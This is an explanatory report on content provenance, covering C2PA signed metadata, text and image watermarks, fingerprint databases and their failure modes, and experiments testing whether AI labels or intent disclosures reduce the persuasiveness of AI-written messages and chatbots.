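# What Content Provenance Can and Cannot Do If Readers Ignore Source Labels

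## What provenance is, and the argument that it fails if readers ignore it

Content provenance is information about where a text, image, sound or video came from, who or what made it, and how it changed afterwards. Art dealers have long used the word for a painting's ownership history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that publishes an open format for recording provenance, did much to shape the word's digital meaning. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content. Microsoft helped found the coalition in 2021, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* reports more than 6,000 members and affiliates supporting the standard.

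Provenance covers both ordinary photographs and synthetic images, so a record may show that a phone took a picture or that an image generator produced it. Recording a file's origins differs from AI detection in the usual sense, in which software has no such record and looks for traces of AI in the content itself. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards agency, makes this distinction.

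Several techniques carry the information. Signed metadata is a record attached to a file under a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the record. C2PA's version is publicly known as Content Credentials. A watermark is a signal in the content itself, usually imperceptible, that a matching detector can find. A fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the content and stores in a database to match later copies. Visible labels are notices that people can read, and they come in two kinds that are easy to confuse. An AI label describes how someone made the content, while a harm label warns that the content may mislead or that fact-checkers have rated it false. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media, makes the same distinction between process and harm.

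Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the output and make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explain that organisations that deploy the systems must tell people about deepfakes, and about texts on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed.

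### Four questions

Someone who asks whether something on a screen is "real" may be asking where it came from, whether anyone has altered it, whether what it says is true, or what its maker wants.

Provenance systems deal most directly with where content came from, but even here the evidence supports less than it seems to. Anthropic now watermarks the text its Claude models generate. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that a detected watermark does not establish who wrote the text, because people also use Claude to proofread or translate their own writing. C2PA's guiding principles make identity optional, so a C2PA record can identify a camera or an editing program without naming the photographer.

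Every C2PA record contains a cryptographic link to its file, and any change to the file invalidates the record. The record also lists actions such as cropping and colour adjustment, but it doesn't show whether an edit mattered. A crop may trim some empty sky or remove the other half of a confrontation, so C2PA's guidance for interface designers suggests showing viewers the region that changed. The guidance also warns against the phrase "Made with AI", because it doesn't tell viewers whether someone used AI to generate the whole picture or to retouch a corner.

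C2PA's software checks that a record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers. By design, it checks neither the truth of the signer's statements about the file nor the truth of the content, which may be false even if those statements are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these techniques, that validated provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". How much to trust the content depends on how much one trusts the signer.

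Purpose is the hardest of the four to record. A camera can log a time and place automatically, but no device can log why somebody wants a message to spread. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) mainly criticize current rules for covering what a system is but not what it is meant to do. They propose an intent disclosure, a notice of what a chatbot is arguing for and under what instructions. They concede that such a notice depends on what the chatbot's operator reports and can itself mislead.

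### Four cases

The questions come apart in practice, and four cases show where.

| Case | Where it came from | Altered? | True? | Maker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true essay written by AI | A language model | Perhaps lightly edited | Yes | Possibly advocacy |
| An AI image illustrating a real event | An image generator | No original to alter | The event is real; the picture does not record it | Usually illustration |
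| A genuine photograph with a false caption | A camera | No | The caption is false | Often deception |
| A genuine recording that its subject calls fake | A microphone or camera | No | The recording is accurate; the denial is false | Any; it is the denier who has something to hide |

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues used texts much like the true essay in an experiment that Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) summarises. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write short policy arguments, for example that colleges should pay their athletes, and edited the text by hand only to correct factual errors. An AI label on such a text is accurate but doesn't indicate whether the text's facts are right. Readers may still treat it as a warning. In the user study behind *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), "Made with AI" labels led readers to discount accurate AI text as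 well as fabricated text. Gallegos and colleagues, however, found no significant change in how accurate people judged the arguments to be.

Suppose a news site illustrates a real flood with an AI-generated picture of a flooded street. An AI label is useful here, because the picture is no evidence of what the street looked like. But readers who doubt the picture may also doubt that the flood happened. In an experiment that *Unspectacular Feed* reviews, AI labels made participants more sceptical of true claims shown with labelled AI images. Participants also became more receptive to false claims shown with human-made images.

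That second effect matters for the photograph with a false caption. NIST warns that a legitimate item can pass every technical check and still deceive when somebody takes it out of context, and that the checks may then create a false sense of trust. C2PA's signature covers the photograph's file, but the caption is usually in the post around it, so changing the caption doesn't invalidate the signature. A ten-year-old picture of a riot keeps its valid credentials under a caption that dates it to last night. If the camera signed the date and place, the record might still expose the lie, but only if somebody opens it and compares it with the caption.

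With the disputed recording, the task is to raise confidence in something genuine. The person on the tape calls it a deepfake and hopes people will believe this because they already fear fakes. Writers on misinformation call this advantage the liar's dividend. A record signed at the moment of capture would help rebut the claim, but the lack of one wouldn't show whether the recording is genuine. The denier may also benefit from what Young and colleagues call "reversal" attacks, in which someone adds or alters a credential or watermark so that authentic material looks synthetic.

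### The sceptical argument

Doubts about provenance grew out of experiments on persuasion, meaning the change in a person's attitude or belief that a message causes (how credible the person says the message is, is a separate matter). Set out in steps, the case against provenance runs:

1. Provenance matters only by changing what readers believe.
2. It reaches readers only through labels.
3. Labels that readers see and believe do not change how far a message persuades them.
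4. So provenance is pointless.

Premise (1) is close to the official rationale. The European Commission says that people should know when they encounter AI-generated content so that they can make informed decisions, calibrate their trust and avoid deception. In its guidance for designers, C2PA also describes the aim as helping people decide how much to trust what they see. If that is the purpose, a label that doesn't change anyone's trust has failed by its makers' own standard.

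Common sense supports premise (2). A cryptographic signature means nothing to someone scrolling on a phone until software turns it into something visible. European regulators also distinguish invisible marks from visible notices. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a law firm's note for companies, points out that a provider's invisible mark does not meet the separate duty to give people a clear notice of a deepfake.

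Premise (3) rests on experiments in which AI labels barely changed how persuasive the content was, such as those of Gallegos and colleagues with written messages and of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr with a chatbot. Neither team infers (4). Gallegos and colleagues recommend other safeguards alongside labels, including media literacy education, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a notice of intent to the AI label.

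The argument is weak between (1) and (3) because "believe" is ambiguous. The labels in the Gallegos experiment changed people's beliefs about who had written the message, but not their support for the policy. If premise (1) covers beliefs of every kind, then (4) does not follow, because the labels changed one. The sceptic has to mean that provenance matters only by changing what readers think of the message itself. That stronger claim needs its own defence. A person who wants to know whether a friend wrote a letter of condolence or had a chatbot write it cares about origin for its own sake, and would still care if every sentence in the letter were true.

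The sceptic also needs premise (3) to hold for photographs and videos, and for notices about something other than AI, but the two experiments tested arguments in words. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their results do not settle whether labels help with AI content in feeds, where users may not otherwise know who or what made a post.

### Three ways of ignoring a label

Readers who "ignore" labels may not see them, may see them but not believe them, or may believe them but give the message as much weight as before. These problems need largely different remedies. When people miss a label, it may be too small or badly placed, or a platform may have dropped the underlying data. When people disbelieve a label, the problem is the signer's reputation or forgery, and visible marks are easy to forge and remove. When people believe a label but give the message the same weight anyway, a bigger or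 more secure label will not help, because they have already seen and believed it.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants belong to this last group. Of those who were shown the AI label, 97.8% correctly recalled it afterwards, so failure to notice the label doesn't explain the result. In every experimental condition, including the one with no label, 98 to 99% of people knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Premise (3) concerns only people in this last group, so a sceptic who points to labels that nobody notices is objecting to their design, which could be fixed.

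It is also not always a mistake to believe a label and trust the content just as much. This is arguably the right response to the true essay, because the reader can weigh the reasons on the page, and those are no worse for having come from a model. A generated picture that someone passes off as a news photograph is different, because its value as evidence depends on a camera having been there. A reader who accepts that no camera was there but still treats the picture as proof is making a mistake.

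### Three functions

The argument so far has been only about readers. From the start, C2PA's guiding principles have also included newsrooms, social media platforms and legal systems among the expected users. Their uses of provenance fall under three functions.

The reader function is to inform someone who is deciding what to make of a piece of content. The sceptic's premises apply only to this function. The premise most open to challenge is (3), that labels don't change how persuasive content is, even when people see and believe them. Experiments can test this, and the results may differ between an essay and a video, or between an AI label and an intent disclosure.

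The platform function is to inform the automated decisions of services that distribute content. A platform can use a machine-readable mark to rank, restrict or count posts without showing anyone a label. European lawmakers had this use in mind. Recital 136 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, links the marking duties to the obligation of very large platforms to find and reduce systemic risks, such as harm to elections from AI-generated disinformation. This function calls premise (2) into question, because provenance would then affect readers by changing what appears in their feeds. Under the recital, the requirement to label AI content should not influence a decision on whether that content is illegal, which keeps the question of origin separate from the others.

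The forensic function of provenance is to support an investigation or a proof. It puts premise (1) in doubt because the person whose belief matters is an investigator, an editor or a judge, who may alone decide what thousands of others see or what a court accepts. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance is most valuable to the institutions where such people work, as infrastructure for auditing, with no guarantee that fakes disappear. C2PA's guidance to designers describes four levels of display, from a small icon for everybody to a full technical view for journalists, forensic experts and legal teams. Young and colleagues consider some weaker signals unfit for public display but would give investigators access to them.

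If a sceptic widens premise (1) to count judges and editors as readers, premise (2) no longer fits, because a forensic examiner works from the full record and does not need a label. The evidence for premise (3) does not cover these readers either, because it comes from surveys of the public.

Claude's text watermark shows that a provenance mark can be useful for checking content even when it doesn't inform readers. Readers can't see it, and Anthropic currently limits its detector to approved organisations, among them regulators, law enforcement, news media and fact-checkers, and to some business customers who must check their own output. Unless the publisher adds a notice, the watermark doesn't help readers.

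## What signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints can show

A check for Claude's watermark returns a probability, while a check of a C2PA record returns a pass or a fail. But the C2PA check settles a narrower question than most people would guess, as following one photograph through the system shows.

### One photograph through C2PA

Digital cameras write the date, time and lens settings into each picture file, usually in a format called EXIF. These entries are unprotected, so anyone can change them with ordinary software. A camera that supports the C2PA standard also adds a signed record called a manifest.

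The record starts with statements about the picture, called assertions. According to C2PA's technical overview, these can cover subjects such as how the file was made, what device captured it and any edits. For the fire picture, they might give the camera model, the time and the action "created".

The camera then computes a hash of the picture, a short string of characters derived from the file. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The camera includes the hash in the assertions to tie them to this picture.

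Next the camera bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that is meant never to leave the device. The matching public key lets anyone check the signature but not produce one. A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the record also contains a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for whose key it is. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type that websites use, because its designers preferred established standards to new ones.

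A certificate authority could vouch for anyone, so the checking software also needs a list of trusted authorities. C2PA opened a conformance programme in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. The programme certifies products and certificate authorities against C2PA's specification and governs the official trust list.

At the newspaper, a picture editor crops the photograph and brightens it. The file no longer matches the camera's hash, so the camera's signature doesn't cover the new version. If the editing program supports C2PA, it writes a second record with a new hash and assertions for the crop and the brightening, includes the camera's record as an "ingredient", and signs the result with its own key. The published picture carries a short chain of records, and each link depends on a different signer. If the program doesn't support C2PA, the chain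 breaks at this edit.

A reader's software can now check the picture, following the steps Young and colleagues describe. It looks for a signed record in the file, verifies the signature, and confirms that the signer's certificate is valid and appears on a trust list. Then it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record.

Version 2.4, the current version of the specification, distinguishes well-formed, valid and trusted records, according to Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance*, a consultancy's assessment of the field. A well-formed record has the right structure, a valid record also passes the signature and hash checks, and a trusted record also has a signer on the trust list. Version 2.4 also covers web pages and plain text and includes a standard assertion for disclosing the use of AI.

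If the picture passes every check, the holder of a particular key signed the record and the file has not changed since. C2PA's security guidance allows the signer to be a pseudonym, an online service or a piece of hardware, and for the original fire picture it is the camera. The checks don't show whether the fire was real or when it happened, because the camera would have produced an equally valid signature for a blaze on a film set, or with its clock set to the wrong year.

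Failing to find a provenance record supports no conclusion about a file. C2PA can reveal tampering, but its security guidance says it doesn't protect against someone removing the whole record. Screenshots and file conversion also remove it, even when nobody intends to deceive, and many social media platforms drop it on upload.

### When the camera is the signer

Signing at the moment of capture means there is no delay between the event and the first trustworthy record of it. Several cameras can do this, including Leica's M11-P and Canon's EOS R1, and so can Google's Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones. The device doesn't need an internet connection to sign, so people can also use it to record events where the network is down.

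Signatures made on a personal device are harder to trust because the device belongs to the person whose honesty may be in question. When a company generates and signs an image in its own data centre, the administrators have good reason to prevent the signing service from signing false assertions. On an ordinary PC, as Young and colleagues explain, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the assertions. Hardware can stop someone from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program on the same PC from using it. Phones offer better protection because Android and iOS can report whether the expected program is running without interference.

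Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and they ask manufacturers to put signing in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware. They also point to version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA 2026, dated 5 January), which first let certificates indicate how secure the signing environment was. Software can therefore treat a weakly protected camera differently from a well-protected server.

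On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware for its Z6 III camera. Photographers could request a certificate through Nikon's cloud service and load it onto the camera, which then recorded the model, the date and time, and the photographer in each picture. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, describes the format as "difficult to tamper with". On 4 September, Nikon confirmed a technical issue after a photographer named Adam Horshack demonstrated that a Z6 III could put a valid Nikon signature on an image that shouldn't have had one. The signatures were genuine and the cryptography was intact, but the camera would sign images it should have rejected.

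Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, decided to revoke every certificate it had issued. Revoking a certificate means publishing a notice that it is no longer valid, which works only if the checking software looks for the notice and acts on it. heise online's *Photo news* reported that some checking sites kept accepting the wrongly signed images, and PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) concluded that fully solving the problem would require changing the validation tools.

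Part of the trouble is a sensible rule in an earlier version of C2PA's security guidance, under which a record stays valid even if the signer's certificate later expires or is revoked. Without such a rule, a newspaper's archive would lose its credentials every time a certificate expired. A trusted time-stamp, a separate signed statement of when the signature existed, shows whether the signature came first. The rule works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, because signatures from before the theft can stand. It works badly in the Nikon case because the flaw was in the firmware from its first day, so no date separates good signatures from bad ones. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* argued for revoking all the certificates, since images signed through the flaw would otherwise go on validating even after a fix.

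The drawback is that authentic photographs also lose their verified status. A photograph of a real fire taken on 30 August 2025 could pass verification on the day it was published and fail a month later, even though the file had not changed.

### How a text watermark works

A watermark is harder to lose than signed metadata because it is part of the content. In text, it is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In the simplest design, before a language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves, one of them favoured. When several tokens would do equally well, the model tends to pick one from the favoured half, which the United Nations University calls the "green list". The halves change with each token, so readers don't notice the pattern.

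Somebody with the key can go back through a text and count. Take a passage of 200 tokens. If its writer knew nothing of the key, about half the tokens, 100, should fall in the favoured set by chance. Suppose the count is 130. Chance alone makes such counts vary with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. The score is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

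z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked passage would reach 130 or more about once in 70,000 tries. That is strong evidence of a watermark.

The strength of the evidence depends heavily on the length of the text. If 26 of 40 tokens are favoured, the share is the same 65%, but z is only 1.9, and about one unmarked text in 25 would score that high. If 520 of 800 are favoured, z is about 8.5. Mixing in human writing also weakens the signal. If a person had written half of the 200 tokens, the expected number of favoured tokens would be 65 + 50 = 115, and z would fall to about 2.1.

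Claude's watermark is a subtler design, based on the SynthID-Text method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a random number normally settles the choice between suitable words, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about cold weather. The watermark instead derives that number from the key and the few preceding words. Claude still uses "overcast" in some sentences and "grey" in others, much as it would without the watermark. Anthropic compares this with playing Monopoly using the digits of pi in place of dice. The moves look random to the players, but somebody who knows pi can work out afterwards where they came from. As in the 200-token example, each free choice adds a little evidence.

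A model can watermark text only where it has a choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages therefore carry a sparser watermark than chatty ones, and code generally carries less than prose. A translation by Claude carries a full watermark because Claude chose every word, although the ideas are somebody else's. Whether a proofread text carries a detectable watermark depends on how much Claude changed. Anthropic says that corrections to grammar and punctuation alone may be too few to register, and warns on its help page that a proofread text can carry a mark.

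Anthropic's detector can estimate whether Claude had a part in a text, but it cannot recognise another company's model, which would use a different key and perhaps a different method. A negative result therefore doesn't indicate that a human wrote the text. The watermark contains no information about the user. Anthropic has been adding it to models released before August 2026, though on some of the older ones it isn't reliable under every setting.

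Text watermarks are still less common than image watermarks. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI's efforts focused mainly on images and audio. *OpenAI pushes content credentials further into generated media* (2026), a news brief from May, describes OpenAI combining Content Credentials with SynthID, Google DeepMind's family of watermarks, and offering a tool to check for both.

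An image watermark is a set of tiny pixel changes that software can read even after moderate editing. It can hold little data, so it often contains just an identification number that points to a fuller record in a database. A public detector lets anybody check a picture, but it also lets attackers practise defeating it. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

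### How many alarms are right

A watermark z-score of 4.2 means that unmarked text seldom scores that high. The score alone doesn't give the probability that a particular text is marked, because that also depends on how common marked texts are among those tested.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 items (5%) carry a watermark, and a detector flags 90% of the marked items and 1% of the unmarked ones. It flags 450 marked items and 95 unmarked ones, so about 83% of its flags are correct and roughly one in six is a false alarm. If the false-positive rate is 0.1%, it flags only about 10 unmarked items, and about 98% of its flags are correct.

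The picture changes again when marked items are rarer. The table keeps the 90% detection rate throughout.

| Share of items with a mark | Alarms that are right, 1% false-positive rate | Alarms that are right, 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |

So a detector with a 1% error rate may be useless for searching a large archive in which watermarked texts are very rare, but it can still be useful to an editor. If the editor has independent reasons to think there is a 50% chance that a submission came from Claude, a positive result raises the probability to about 99%.

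Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but they will then miss more watermarks. In the 200-token design, a threshold of z = 2.3 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, and a threshold of 3.1 gives about 0.1%. The half-human passage, with an expected z of 2.1, would usually score below both.

### Fingerprints and their databases

Fingerprinting matches codes in a database and leaves the content unchanged. The hash in a C2PA record cannot be used to find similar pictures, because any edit changes it completely. Image fingerprints use soft hashes, which change only slightly when the picture does.

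One simple fingerprinting method shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than the average, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. A compressed copy will have nearly the same 64 values as the original, and a picture of something else usually won't. Other methods convert the image into waves or use machine learning.

Companies have relied on fingerprinting for years. Microsoft's PhotoDNA finds known images of child sexual abuse, and Google's Content ID finds copyright-protected material. Both can find only items that somebody has already added to the database. A new photograph has no match, which shows only that nobody has registered it. What an investigator learns from a match depends on what the person who registered the item wrote down. For the old riot photograph with the false caption, a match with a dated archive copy would show that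 the caption is false.

Soft hashes tolerate small differences, so two different pictures can have the same code. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches, which requires storing thumbnails as well as codes and raises the cost. A company that generates images on a large scale would have to keep an entry for each one. If its hash function turns out to be weak, it may not be able to convert its database to a better function.

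### Lost, false and forged marks

The methods fail in different ways, and the comparison in Young and colleagues' Microsoft study is the most systematic available.

| | Lost marks | False marks | Forged marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Easily lost in conversion, screenshots and uploads | Practically none, since the hash must match exactly | Nobody can forge a signature without the key, but a stolen key or a faulty device can sign falsehoods |
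| Watermark | Survives copying and moderate editing, though not a determined expert | A small rate of false alarms is unavoidable | Possible for somebody who works out the method |
| Fingerprint | Nothing to remove, but heavy changes or a missing entry prevent a match | Different pictures can share a code | Somebody can alter a picture to cause a false match, or attack the database |

Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as intelligence services, to be able to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. They note that malicious content from openly available models will carry no marks at all. They ask what an honest checking tool can safely tell the public about all other content.

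To answer it, they assumed that a company applies all three methods to a picture it generates and signs on its own secure servers, and that databases link each watermark and fingerprint to the picture's C2PA record. Then they listed the 60 combinations of results that a later check might find. In one, for example, the record is missing, the watermark is detectable and the fingerprint leads to a record with a different hash. Only 20 of the combinations allow what they call high-confidence authentication, meaning near-certainty that the file is the one the company signed and that its assertions are unaltered.

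All 20 fall into two situations. In one, the record is still attached, its signature is valid and the hash matches. In the other, the record is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy, and the hash in that copy matches the file. A watermark without a matching hash isn't enough, because the picture may have changed since the company marked it. Fingerprints alone never produce high confidence.

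The second situation only partly solves the problem of lost metadata. If a platform removes the record but leaves the picture otherwise untouched, the watermark restores everything. If the platform also compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right record, but the result counts as low confidence, one of the weaker signals that Young and colleagues would rather leave to investigators.

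Under their definition, the best evidence is available for pictures that a large company generated on its own servers, because the signer knows its assertions are accurate. A photograph of a real fire from an offline camera gets a weaker guarantee, even though people shown in it may want to dismiss it as fake.

### Whether combining the methods answers the critics

Critics have long complained that these technologies are overpromised. *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, argued that the hype might be hiding "very real system challenges" that had already kept watermarks from being widely used for older purposes, such as tracking digital content and managing copyright. Rubinlake's assessment cites a later RAND commentary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, for its warning against overstating what provenance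 systems can do for security. The assessment also advises organisations to write down what provenance does and does not prove.

In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues analyzed C2PA's specifications using formal methods, which test mathematically whether a protocol has the properties its designers want. They found that the specifications do not meet their stated security goals, and they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

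The standard's supporters reply that nobody should rely on one method. Paquin (2025), a co-author of the Microsoft study, compares Content Credentials to a clothing label, which people can remove, omit or fake. He says that watermarks and fingerprints can recover missing records or help determine origin independently. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, makes the same case in *Durable Content Credentials*. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and partner agencies in other countries also described this combined approach in a 2025 information sheet.

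Layering watermarks with signed metadata is a good answer to the complaint that records get lost. It does much less to answer Golaszewski and colleagues, who object to the protocol that produces the records. If a record is misleading, a watermark can only recover the same misleading record, and layering does not correct false assertions in it.

Signed metadata and watermarks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that one image can carry a cryptographically valid C2PA record of human authorship and, in its pixels, a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Both marks pass their own checks because neither check takes account of the other's result. Software that reads only one mark would miss the contradiction, so a checking tool has to run both checks and compare the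 results.

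## Labels on written and conversational arguments

Suppose the watermark survives, the software reads it correctly, and the reader sees a truthful AI label beside the text. According to premise (3) of the sceptic's argument, the text will still persuade that reader as much as it would have without the label. The best support for this premise comes from experiments on written messages and chatbot conversations.

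### One message, three bylines

The simplest test keeps the words fixed and changes only the stated author. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, ran this test on 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, read a message in favour of it, and rated it again. The proposals concerned geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. Few people had firm views on these proposals yet. If they had, the messages would have persuaded them little, leaving little effect for a label to reduce.

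GPT-4o wrote every message. Some participants read that an "expert AI model" had written the text, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no author label.

The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average, and 92.0% of the people who saw a byline believed it. But the AI label did not significantly change the size of the shift compared with either the human byline or no byline. It also did not significantly change whether people intended to share the message.

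"No significant difference" can mean that two groups were alike or that the sample was too small to tell them apart, so the confidence intervals matter. Compared with no byline, the AI label increased the shift by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have reduced the message's effect of nearly 10 points by more than about 1.7. Compared with the human expert's byline, the interval is −2.89 to 0.80, so the label could have reduced the effect by almost 30%. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the participants who had not believed their byline, the estimated reduction compared with the human expert grew to 1.82 points (p = 0.063). A human expert's byline may make a message slightly more persuasive than an AI label does. But a labelling law would mostly produce the comparison with no byline, because human texts would carry no label.

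The label gave many readers new information. In the group without a byline, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure. But the label, "expert AI model", was also flattering, and this experiment can't rule out that a plain "AI-generated" would weaken the message more.

### Conversations with a supposed human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in how much a chatbot changed people's beliefs when some were told they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". The speaker's identity might matter more in a conversation than on a page, because a chatbot can answer objections. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or some other belief that experts reject. Each then had a short chat with GPT-4o, which argued against the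 belief. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs.

The word "expert" is the weak point because it only implies a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly wrote as if their partner had been human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different answer with a similar method in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. Their 554 participants held conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 and debated them with Claude Sonnet 4. Some knew that they were talking to an AI. Others believed that their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and spelling mistakes to make this convincing. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants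 who knew their partner was an AI and 13 among those who believed it was human.

Part of that gap may come from who stayed in the sample. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible participants. About 180 people remained in the human group. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall among everyone who received the human label would have been roughly 9 points, close to the AI group's 7. That assumption is pessimistic, but some of the difference would probably disappear if they were included.

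The rest may be specific to health. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes experiments by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. Ballot and colleagues note that people are especially wary of AI in medicine, and their participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI. Across topics, the average difference is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators were equally able to change attitudes.

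### The chatbot that showed its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the AI label and an intent disclosure in the same experiment. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each gave their opinion on one of 60 policy proposals, talked to a chatbot for two to six rounds, and gave their opinion again. The researchers presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They told the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to persuade with new facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

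One group saw a bare chat window. A second group saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds, then a banner throughout the chat. The third group saw the same card with a warning that the chatbot would try to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the text of its instructions to hide this aim. The server that ran the chatbot never received the group assignments, so the chatbot could not adapt to them.

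Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with the AI label. It rose by 6.3 points when the purpose and instructions were disclosed.

Before collecting data, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided to treat any effect of the AI label smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as practically zero. After adjustment for people's starting opinions, the estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies within that margin, so their equivalence test ruled out larger effects in either direction. The Gallegos comparison with no byline allows a similarly small range of effects, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label was plain and did not mention expertise.

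Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it gave participants no new information. Nearly everybody in all three groups already knew they were talking to a chatbot, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label later remembered seeing one. That probably explains much of their result. It can't explain the result for written messages, where most readers in the unlabelled group did not know who the author was and the label still made no measurable difference.

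The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI label alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26), and the estimated effect was a reduction on all 60 issues. About a fifth of recipients did not recall the disclosure. For those who took it in, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate a reduction of 8.57 points.

### Persuasion knowledge

They explain the result with the theory of persuasion knowledge, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. Persuasion knowledge is what people know about the motives and tactics of those who try to influence them. A shopper who takes a salesman's remark about the weather for small talk will chat back. Once she recognises it as the start of a pitch, she begins to ask what he wants and which facts he is leaving out. An AI label doesn't trigger this change, because it applies to a chatbot used as a neutral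 reference tool as well as to one used for campaigning.

The measurements fit the theory. People who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that somebody had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing back more in their heads. In the chat transcripts, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the group with no label. They did not become significantly angrier or leave sooner. However, people reported their awareness, arguing back and anger only after the final opinion question, so these answers can't show that the extra scepticism came first and caused the smaller shift in opinion.

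Rauchfleisch and Jungherr name other limits. The disclosure both stated the chatbot's aim and revealed that it had been told to hide it, so nobody knows how much each part contributed to the effect. They tested one model and one style of persuasion, on issues chosen because earlier participants' views on them had shifted easily. People may also get used to such notices and stop reading them. The disclosure also led people to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties, although an automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate.

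A notice apparently does not have to describe the particular chatbot to reduce persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave Americans a general warning before a political conversation. It explained that people can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may then present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 participants, such warnings cut persuasion by 48%. In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side their chatbot would take made no significant difference.

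Debunking is an exception. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested variations of a conversation in which an AI argues against a participant's conspiracy theory. The debunking worked about as well when participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Only 132 people were in this group, but the researchers had planned their groups to be large enough to detect a halving of the effect, so a drop as large as the one in the British experiment would probably have shown up. Of the changes tested, only telling the AI to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the debunking.

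### Trust ratings and changed minds

Many experiments on labels measure how credible, accurate or trustworthy readers find a text, not whether it changes their minds. AI labels often lower these ratings. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports such a drop with few broader effects, and *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that readers rate even true headlines lower when they carry the label.

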